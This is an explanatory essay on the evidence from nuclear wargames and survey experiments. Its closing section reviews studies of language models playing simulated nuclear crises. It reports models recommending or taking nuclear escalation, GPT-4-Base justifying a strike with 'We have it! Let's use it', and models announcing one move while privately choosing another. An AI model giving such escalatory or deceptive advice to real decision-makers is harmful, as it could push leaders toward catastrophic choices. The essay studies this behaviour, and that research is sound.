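The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the US government. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many of which included senior American officials. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. If these were a random sample of such games, the true rate of nuclear use could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent.

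The records also contain the players' reasons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that players mentioned fear of retaliation or escalation in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine and worries about reputation in eight. They made ethical arguments in three and raised concern about setting a precedent in one. Ludvik concludes that if there was a nuclear taboo, most policymakers didn't share it.

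Emery interprets the players' silence about morality differently. Defense experts of the period considered moral arguments unprofessional, so players with moral objections may have kept quiet or presented them as practical doubts. Officials in the 1961 Berlin crisis may have done the same. Pauly's study is therefore good evidence that fear of retaliation mattered, but weaker evidence that morality didn't matter.

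It is also hard to know how much restraint the 24 other games required. Ludvik points out that Pauly's appendix describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, the players' restraint would not be surprising. A game called DETEX is more informative. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the American players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks. According to Emery, when players did use nuclear weapons, American troops were facing serious defeat.

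Results also depend on who plays. Pauly found that these officials and experts were more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

### Proud Prophet and RAND's autonomous systems

Proud Prophet, played in 1983, is probably the best-known nuclear wargame. *Nuclear War Games* (2024) reports that it lasted several days and that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) reports that it ended in a nuclear exchange and a final message that read "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Rautenbach adds that the game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

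A plan for limited nuclear war depends on control working the first time, so a single failure by well-informed players was a good reason to reexamine the plan, even though one game can't show that control always fails.

A more recent game included AI directly. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues 2020), players fought a conventional conflict with autonomous systems on both sides. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, much as a government might put bombers on alert. The results suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

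Exploratory games are good for finding behavior like this signaling, which a designer might never have thought to ask about. But an opponent can't verify either a software setting or a promise of human control, so the signal works only if the opponent believes it. The result about speed is weaker evidence. It shows that fast systems can cause unintended escalation, but not that they cause more of it than slower ones, because there were no matching games with slower forces. The game also provides no direct evidence about nuclear use, since it covered a conventional crisis.

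### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

For *Confronting Armageddon*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2024) ran a nuclear wargame 15 times, far more than is usual. The project, by MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had 85 players. They acted as military commanders during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028 and could recommend nuclear use or a settlement.

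Five games ended with China withdrawing from Taiwan, and five with China keeping part of the island. Three ended in a nuclear exchange that killed millions, one ended with the Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed, and one had no result. The invasion came close to defeat in 12 games, and in seven of those the China team turned to nuclear weapons. The outcome then depended on the American response.

| American response to Chinese nuclear use | Games | Result |
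|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the war | 2 | China keeps part of Taiwan |
| Attack China's nuclear forces | 1 | China keeps part of Taiwan |
| Attack cities, or targets within them | 3 | All-out nuclear war |
| Attack Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the situation before the war |

The last response looks best, and the study recommends preparing for it, but players tried it in only one game, where it worked. There is stronger evidence that facing defeat creates pressure to use nuclear weapons. This pressure appeared in seven games with different players, and it matches what happened in the older games that Pauly studied.

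Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, reports on two games in which the American team launched a large attack on China's nuclear forces. China's surviving mobile missiles destroyed several American cities, and China got a favorable outcome both times. The games are useful evidence about how people might bargain after an incomplete disarming strike, but they don't show that such a strike would be incomplete, because adjudication determined how many missiles survived. A game whose designers assumed that AI could track every launcher would have gone differently.

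All-out war occurred in three of the 15 games (20 percent), but the study warns against inferring a probability of nuclear use from its results. Because the 85 participants produced only 15 outcomes, the result is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. The games also left out the political leaders who might have overruled the commanders.

### Do players behave like leaders?

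Players in a wargame know that their decisions will not kill anyone. Averch and Lavin wrote that no game could reproduce the emotions of a real crisis, and that their games were poor at prediction partly for that reason. Defenders of wargaming reply that players take the games surprisingly seriously. Emery cites a survey of 77 participants in MIT's games, of whom 65 percent described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".

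This shows that players care, but it doesn't show that they choose as they would in a real crisis, when fear might make a leader more careful or quicker to fire.

Players may also expect action, since someone who gives up a week for a nuclear wargame probably doesn't expect the crisis to fade away. The rules can add to the pressure to act. In the RAND social scientists' game, the referee could ask players who wanted to pass to justify doing nothing, and could discuss reasons to change their minds. Pauly's results are a good reply to the strongest version of this objection, since players avoided nuclear weapons in 24 of 26 games. But players could still have taken more risks than real officials would at lower levels of conflict.

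### Who decides what happens

Sponsors and designers can steer a game toward the result they want. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2026, describes a 15-participant exercise whose scenario was designed to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into a war. It concludes that the escalation could stay limited and that the United States would be short of smaller nuclear weapons. The CSIS and MIT team, by contrast, concluded that the United States needs no more nuclear weapons than it already plans to build.

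Matthew Cancian lists the Heritage Foundation among the groups calling for a larger and more varied arsenal, so its game supported a policy it already favored, which is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it. The games' designs also differed. Heritage's players advised their governments as executive committees, while the CSIS and MIT players played military commanders. Sponsors don't always get a convenient answer, either. The Pentagon paid for the CSIS and MIT study, according to Cancian and Heginbotham in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, and the study recommended against buying additional types of nuclear weapon.

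Umpires have a more direct influence. In the Taiwan games, early losses convinced two American teams that they were losing, though the umpires believed the United States would recover. One team accepted a bad settlement and the other used nuclear weapons. The study calls the second team's belief mistaken, but that judgment depends on the game's combat model, which tended to give China early success and later setbacks. The same model produced the failing invasions that drove Chinese teams to use nuclear weapons, so the study's main finding might not apply if a real invasion succeeded quickly.

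Fixed rules or software would stop umpires from improvising, but the game would still depend on judgment. RAND's social scientists made this point about the mathematicians, whose opinions still shaped the numbers they chose. Publishing the rules is a better remedy because outsiders can then change an assumption and play the game again.

### Where the records stop

Secrecy often prevents this. The Pentagon released its amphibious warfare report only after litigation, and Reddie writes in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* that designers often treat their games as intellectual property. But Ludvik notes that censors reviewing the files of old games care more about weapons data than about what the players said, so researchers can read franker discussions of nuclear use in these games than they can usually find for real crises.

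A more serious gap, which opening every file would not fill, is that many wargames don't let players choose whether to use nuclear weapons or play out what follows. Air Force Global Strike Command and a missile wing write, in the research topic published by Air University, that umpires steer many current simulations away from escalation and that others stop as soon as nuclear hostilities begin. Matthew Cancian likewise found that most earlier wargames either ended at nuclear use or scripted it.

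There can be sensible reasons for limiting escalation in a game. Officers who came to practice moving supplies will learn little if a nuclear strike destroys their base on the first morning. But researchers then get no data on the decisions that follow the first nuclear explosion, where they need it most. A count of games without nuclear use is also of little use unless the records show that players were free to go further.

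The CSIS and MIT games continued past the first use of nuclear weapons, which is their greatest advantage. Even these games did not cover the political upheaval that would follow a nuclear war, because the designers had no way to model it.

### Games compared with later events

People have compared a few wargames with real events other than nuclear war. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, said during the Cuban Missile Crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He had recently taken part in those games, so he was in a good position to judge. But he was describing how the crisis felt to him and did not compare a forecast with what happened.

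Admiral Chester Nimitz claimed that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated every Japanese tactic in the Second World War except kamikaze attacks. The college had been running games since the 1880s, and over decades of play almost any tactic might come up. A fair test would also count the tactics that appeared in the games but not in the war.

The best case is the Sigma series, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967 to explore American options in Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes how the series repeatedly led to the same result, though the scenarios, rules and players changed. In the games, bombing failed to break North Vietnam, and the United States became stuck in a long and costly war. The first game's report came two years before the major American escalation and contained a warning that any troops sent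 would "be there for some time".

Sigma's record is impressive, but researchers chose to write about it because it turned out to be right. To know how reliable such games are, we would need a list of all of them, including those that predicted wars that never happened. One of the 1964 Sigma games is in Pauly's collection, and its players decided against nuclear weapons because they saw no practical use for them. The United States did not use them in Vietnam either, but this is weak evidence that the game was reliable, since most people could have predicted it without a wargame.

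CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball both recorded that playing the games had reduced their confidence in bombing, and Ball cited one game when he argued against an air campaign in 1964. General Curtis LeMay, who had also played, was among the critics who called the games biased. One complaint was that they gave too little weight to airpower. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought they focused too much on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

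## Repeated wargames and survey experiments

The Sigma games on Vietnam repeatedly produced the same result, but too much changed between games for anyone to isolate the cause. Researchers have since designed games to avoid this problem.

### The complexity-scarcity gap

Nuclear crises fall into the complexity-scarcity gap because they are too complex and too rare to model well. Lakkaraju and colleagues explain that most formal models of deterrence have two players who each decide once, and that adding a third player or hidden information can make the best strategies impractical to compute. Databases of past disputes are large but contain few nuclear crises.

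Some researchers propose to make up for the missing data with experimental wargames. They run the same game many times and randomly assign players to a control condition or to a treatment condition that differs in only one factor, which lets them measure that factor's effect. Fixed rules, rather than an umpire, determine the results of players' moves.

Researchers can also use the results to build computer models. In early games of this kind, fighting in the first rounds tended to keep the players fighting, which suggests that a simulated leader needs a memory of earlier rounds. But a model built this way would reproduce anything unrealistic about how people play the game.

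### How SIGNAL works

The largest project of this kind is SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two American nuclear weapons laboratories developed. Three players run the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has only conventional forces but gets extra resources and a bonus point to compensate.

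Each game has five rounds, and each round has three phases:

1. In the signaling phase, players talk, trade and threaten. They place up to 12 tokens on the map to show where they might act, and lay up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not exactly what it does. Laying a card costs money, and any token may be a bluff.
2. In the action phase, players take turns in random order. Each can use a card on a hexagon with one of their tokens, or pass.
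3. In the upkeep phase, players collect income, feed their populations and update their scores.

Players score points, relative to the other two players, for building, controlling resources and keeping their own territory, so they can win without fighting.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that in early tests, even a slight resemblance to a real country changed how people played. The designers therefore gave the map unfamiliar coastlines and avoided having a red country. They also attached no special penalty to nuclear weapons, which cost about as much to use as other weapons, because a penalty would have discouraged the behavior they wanted to study.

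The team ran 44 board games at four events between December 2018 and April 2019, and had collected about 500 online games by the time Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2020. A board game took four hours and an online game about one. Some of the online players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Letchford and colleagues saw that some players did not try to win, and instead provoked others for fun, fired nuclear weapons at random, or tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible.

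### Smaller nuclear weapons in the game and in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum used SIGNAL to study tailored nuclear weapons, such as those with a low explosive yield or a pulse that disables electronics. Supporters think these weapons make deterrence more credible, while critics fear that leaders would be more willing to use them. In the 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, which permanently destroy six hexagons. In the 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disables whatever is on one hexagon.

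The tailored weapons made almost no difference. Reddie and Goldblum's figures imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games in both conditions. The odds of nuclear use (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 2 percent higher with tailored weapons. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 8 percentage points fewer games with nuclear use to 9 points more.

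Part of the problem is the last round, when players know that nobody can retaliate. Without that round, the rate of nuclear use falls to about 61 percent in the control games and 66 percent in the games with tailored weapons. The odds of nuclear use are then 24 percent higher with tailored weapons, but that difference could still be due to chance.

Reddie and Goldblum had no real cases to check the game against, so they compared it with a survey experiment. In this method, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. Respondents advised a fictional leader about a rival's new military base, then a cyberattack of unknown origin, then a nuclear threat. In the survey, the tailored weapons did make escalation more likely, and the effect was statistically significant.

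Both methods also gave some support to the idea that people use small nuclear weapons in place of large ones, though the evidence from the game is very thin. Players used high-yield weapons in about 71 percent of games without the alternatives and 69 percent of games with them.

### When two methods disagree

The two results may not conflict. Only one effect was statistically significant, but an effect of a few percentage points would be compatible with both results. Players who fired at random would also have made a real difference harder to detect in the game.

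If the disagreement is real, the survey's list of options might explain it. An inattentive respondent who picks at random from ten responses, one of them nuclear, has a 10 percent chance of choosing the nuclear one. Adding two tailored nuclear weapons to the list raises that chance to 25 percent without any change in the respondent's views. SIGNAL players also get extra cards, but they have to pay for each one and may suffer retaliation.

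That seems to favor the game, and Reddie and Goldblum stress that the survey result matters because so many researchers in the field rely on surveys. But a president in a crisis would probably also choose from a list that officers had prepared, and might be drawn to a new option because it was on the list. In this respect, the survey could be closer to reality than a five-round game played on a map.

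Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, suggest other reasons for the game's result. Both nuclear-armed players had identical arsenals, which may have canceled out any advantage, or having nuclear weapons at all may matter much more than what kind they are. The paper lists how to validate wargames as an open question.

Researchers could find out why the methods disagree without data from a real war. They could give survey respondents a live opponent, or stop a game halfway and ask its players to choose from the survey's list of options. If the effect disappeared when an opponent could retaliate, the threat of retaliation would be the likely explanation. This still wouldn't show which method better reflects how a real leader would choose.

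### Measuring a change instead of predicting behavior

Critics can reasonably question whether the behavior of anonymous players on a website is relevant to a president's. Lakkaraju and colleagues reply that the goal is to learn how changing one condition affects behavior, not to predict behavior. They point out that internal validity doesn't require players to act as they would in the real world, because the comparison is between two versions of the same game. They also mention players of the game *Eve Online* who spent months planning betrayals, as a sign that people can take a game very seriously.

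This is a good defense of internal validity, but the change seen in the game also has to carry over to a real crisis. Suppose an AI adviser raises the rate of nuclear use in a game from 10 to 20 percent, and real leaders without the adviser would use nuclear weapons in 1 percent of similar crises. With the adviser, the real rate would be 2 percent if the adviser doubles the risk, but 11 percent if it adds ten percentage points. The game's results fit both possibilities, which would lead to very different policies.

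Even the direction of an effect may not carry over to the real world if the factor works through something the game leaves out. Critics of tailored weapons worry that a smaller explosion would weaken the moral barrier to using nuclear weapons. SIGNAL's designers deliberately imposed no such barrier, and players crossed the nuclear threshold in almost three-quarters of games. Because players showed so little restraint to begin with, the game is less suited to testing that worry than to testing whether players who already treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools use them more often when they have more kinds.

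Measuring a change therefore narrows the problem of external validity but does not remove it. Researchers no longer have to show that the game produces realistic rates of nuclear war, but they still have to argue that whatever causes the effect in the game would also be present in a crisis.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

The International Crisis War Game bears more directly on disarming strikes. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) reports on sessions with 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country, "Our State", in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirs up an uprising and takes over a border region. In the second, it invades and mobilizes its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan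 for each crisis, choosing from 16 types of action.

The researchers randomly varied whether a team had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also randomly varied whether the team had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbor had the same kind of weapon against it.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
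|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. None of the teams with only a vulnerability used them, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to fire first, before they lost the ability to fire at all.

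Based on the percentages, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If all nine were among roughly 55 teams with the exploit, and none were among a similar number without it, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about three times in a thousand. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in alert rates in the first crisis.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. This is debatable for teams with the exploit, because their briefing described it as highly likely to succeed. Teams without the exploit provide better evidence. In the second crisis, about 30 percent of them included a cyberattack on the neighbor's nuclear command in their plans, though nobody had told them they could carry it out.

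The cyber weapon was also stronger than a real one is likely to be. Schneider and colleagues designed it that way because if even an extreme weapon had no effect, a weaker one wouldn't either. This makes the lack of preemption by vulnerable teams more convincing, but it weakens the main positive finding, since a less reliable exploit might not have tempted anyone. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the feasibility of such attacks depends on how a network is built, and that highly centralized command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. The game assumed a network close to this centralized kind.

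Some vulnerable teams planned to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the launch. One told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on NC3, even without a nuclear explosion, and planned to inform the neighbor. This fits Horowitz's prediction that states that feel vulnerable will take more risks with automation. But the evidence is what some teams wrote in their plans, and planning a "dead hand" is much easier than building one.

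Teams had no live opponent, and their choices in the first crisis did not affect the second, so nuclear use here means that a team wrote it into its plan. Nine percent of the plans for the second crisis included it, compared with about 73 percent of SIGNAL games. Such a large difference between two games about nuclear-armed rivals is a good reason not to treat either figure as a forecast.

### Would an automated threat work better?

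Schwartz and Horowitz studied the country that receives a nuclear threat. Their theory comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage, because the prospect of a ruinous nuclear war wouldn't deter the machine.

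The respondents, all British, read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatens a nuclear attack on Britain and other European countries. In the human-controlled version, the Russian military has orders to carry out the threat. In the automated version, an AI system will launch as soon as Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

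Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 percent. The added effect of automation was less consistent.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
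| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make the threat more believable? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear effect (0.6 points) |
| Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Did it make an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (1.6 points) |

The first study told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the contrast.

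Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the results are "somewhat inconsistent". According to the theory, automation makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable, but the Members of Parliament (MPs) were more inclined to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, so a new study would have to test them.

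Schwartz and Horowitz also reduced the seven-point scale to support or no support. On that measure, the effect on MPs looks larger, with automation lowering support for defying Russia by about 9 percentage points. But support for defying Russia was the only one of three outcomes to show an effect of automation among MPs. If automation had no effect and the three tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 14 percent of the time.

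Both explicit versions also say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's orders, and the automated version adds that the system is switched on. A real government would find it hard to confirm that such software was switched on. The study therefore measures the effect of an automated threat that people believe is real, which is probably the most favorable condition for such a threat.

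### Realism, engagement and analysis

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between making research games useful for analysis, realistic, and engaging enough for players to care what happens. Improving one tends to harm the others. Realistic detail makes it harder to tell what caused a decision, and it can bore players if, for example, they have to choose uniforms and rations for thousands of soldiers. Removing detail makes analysis easier, but it can also bore players, who may then decide at random.

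The International Crisis War Game has been classed as a largely analytical game. Its fixed scenario lets researchers compare every team directly, but players can't change the course of events. In Island Intercept, a game about a cyber conflict over Taiwan, players act as the United States and China and respond to each other's moves. This makes the game more engaging and realistic, but players may imitate what they think Beijing would do instead of working through the problem themselves. Its designers followed it with a survey experiment, which partly makes up for this weakness.

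Surveys lack most of the engagement of wargames. Respondents finish quickly and face no opponent or consequences. Reddie and colleagues note that people often describe their ideals instead of what they would actually do.

More funding would partly ease the trade-off between realism and the number of runs. Researchers could run a realistic and absorbing game like the CSIS and MIT game about Taiwan hundreds of times if they could pay for it and find the players.

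### How many games are enough?

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI adviser raises the rate of nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent. The approximate number of games they need in each condition is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 reflects two common standards: a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 10 and 20 percent, the sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is about 196.

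| Rates of nuclear use to tell apart | Games per condition | Players in total, at five per game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | About 30 | 300 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 2,000 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 | 6,800 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 | 23,000 |

Players who discuss a decision together produce only one result, so the 580 people in the International Crisis War Game count as 115 observations, or about 29 per condition. A study of that size can reliably detect an increase from 10 to 40 percent, but it would usually miss one from 10 to 20 percent. SIGNAL had more than 200 games per condition and could reliably detect an increase of about 11 percentage points from its high starting rate.

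The last row is the most discouraging because nuclear use is presumably rare in real crises. Designers can make the scenario so tense that many players use nuclear weapons, but then the game resembles only the worst crises. They can also measure a more common action, such as putting forces on alert, and argue that it leads to nuclear use. Rautenbach wants governments and funders to pay for many more experimental wargames on how AI affects nuclear decisions. At this scale, a single well-designed comparison would be a substantial project.

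Surveys need far fewer people than wargames because each respondent counts as a separate observation. Schwartz and Horowitz needed even fewer because they showed every MP both explicit threats and compared each person's two answers. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but respondents may guess the study's purpose or try to seem consistent. The design is harder to use in a wargame because players who have already been through a crisis know what is coming.

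### Experts and ordinary players

Researchers can recruit 2,000 players online, but not 2,000 generals or ministers. Lakkaraju and colleagues say testing is needed to settle whether ordinary people play differently, which they consider an open question. In SIGNAL, which provides a partial test, Reddie and Goldblum found no evidence that games with more players who had worked in national security or knew about nuclear issues were more or less likely to see nuclear use. But they found that each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of high-yield use by about 40 percent. They tested many characteristics, so one or two such results could be due to chance.

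Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 experimental effects measured on both elites and the public. More than 98 percent did not differ in direction, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size. One possible reason, suggested by *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), is that biases that affect what people buy in a supermarket, such as relying on an immediate emotional reaction, may also affect leaders deciding about nuclear weapons.

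Nuclear questions may be an exception, since Schwartz and Horowitz note that several studies have found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on them. Their own study found a gap too. MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out an explicit threat at about 39 percent, while most of the public thought it likely. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs. The small number of MPs doesn't explain why they showed no such increase, because the study could detect a 3.6-point difference between the vague threat and the explicit, human-controlled one. A 12-point effect like the one in the first public study would almost certainly have shown up.

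It is also unclear who counts as an expert. No living person has ordered the use of nuclear weapons in war. Officials know the relevant procedures, weapons and politics, but they have no more experience of the decision itself than anyone else.

Testing whether experts respond differently from ordinary players takes even more games than measuring an effect. Suppose an AI adviser raises nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent among ordinary players and has no effect on experts. To detect that difference with the same reliability, researchers would need about 340 games in each of four groups: experts and ordinary players, with and without the adviser. At five players per game, the two expert groups would require about 3,400 experts, nearly six times as many people as played the International Crisis War Game.

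## Language models as players in simulated nuclear crises

Few researchers could recruit 3,400 experts for one comparison, but a language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, including choices in a game and stated reasons for them. Some researchers use these models as stand-ins for human leaders, to find out what people would do in a crisis. Models that behave nothing like leaders are poor stand-ins. Other researchers study the models themselves, because leaders may take advice from them, and the models' behavior would then matter even if it were nothing like a leader's.

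### Models in place of people

RAND's automated players of the 1980s, the Sams and Ivans, were too opaque for their users. Language models can explain each move in plain English, which seems to solve this problem, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the move.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a wargame that had no nuclear options. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated whole teams of players. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams advised the president on how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed some of the militia, and the teams planned what to do next.

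GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9, respectively. "About as often" means the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams the test could easily miss a gap of 20 percentage points. The count also treats all actions as equally important. Despite its higher count, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats.

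The simulated discussions were less convincing. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the teams did. Researchers therefore couldn't have used these models to learn whether experts play differently from other people.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied language models as possible decision-makers. In each game, one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. Each of the five models played 30 games, ten in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. By the formula used earlier for quiet years, a model with that record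 could still take nuclear action in almost 10 percent of games.

In a neutral scenario with no initial attack, about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. The eight countries took about 570 actions per game, so this averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, ended one explanation for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear actions made up 7 percent of its actions, or about 20 per game.

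These models are long out of date, but the difference between a rate per action and a rate per game still matters because later studies also count nuclear use in different ways.

### Payne's tournament

The most widely discussed study of this kind is a tournament run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model met both rivals six times and a copy of itself once. They led two nuclear-armed states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. A turn went like this:

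1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what to actually do. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numbers.
4. The program revealed both choices at once and shifted territory toward the side that had escalated further. A lead of five points won the game.
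5. Any choice at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which moved it one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent saw the result but not that it was an accident.

The table shows how high each model went. Each one played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Nuclear threat against cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
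|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2, both by accident |

The most quoted result is that 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21, included tactical nuclear use. But Payne counts every option from limited use upward, including two that only threaten an attack on cities. He mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if no one used one later in those games, the count would still be 17 of 21. The models were clearly willing to use battlefield nuclear weapons in this game, though the exact rate is less certain.

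Accidents also complicate the count. They happened in 86 percent of games, and the table records where each action ended up on the ladder, so some crossings of lower thresholds may have been accidental too. Payne separates accidents from choices at the top of the ladder. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these accidents as deliberate choices, so a reader could easily count three chosen nuclear wars instead of one.

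The published figures also conflict on how often nuclear use made opponents back down. Payne's newsletter article *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25 percent, but the paper's text gives that figure for all nuclear-level actions, including signals. The text gives 18 percent for tactical use and above, while the paper's table shows 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 33 percent, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. By all three figures, opponents usually did not back down. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

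Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it reached limited nuclear use or higher in one of its six plays and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight plays and won six. In one of those games it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude won six of six games without a deadline and two of six with one.

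The deadline may not have caused the change, since the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. The games with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and one briefing included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the story. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would settle this fairly easily.

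### Changing the country, the wording and the language

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Inserting different countries and extra sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either.

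The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their responses. Almost all of these choices were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The answers matched across all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same system the same question could therefore get very different advice.

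The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some countries really do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They also tried adding two sentences to the prompt, one warning that the country's survival was at stake and one raising the idea of a strategic nuclear strike. These increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. No human experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the study whether the models are more or less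 aggressive than people.

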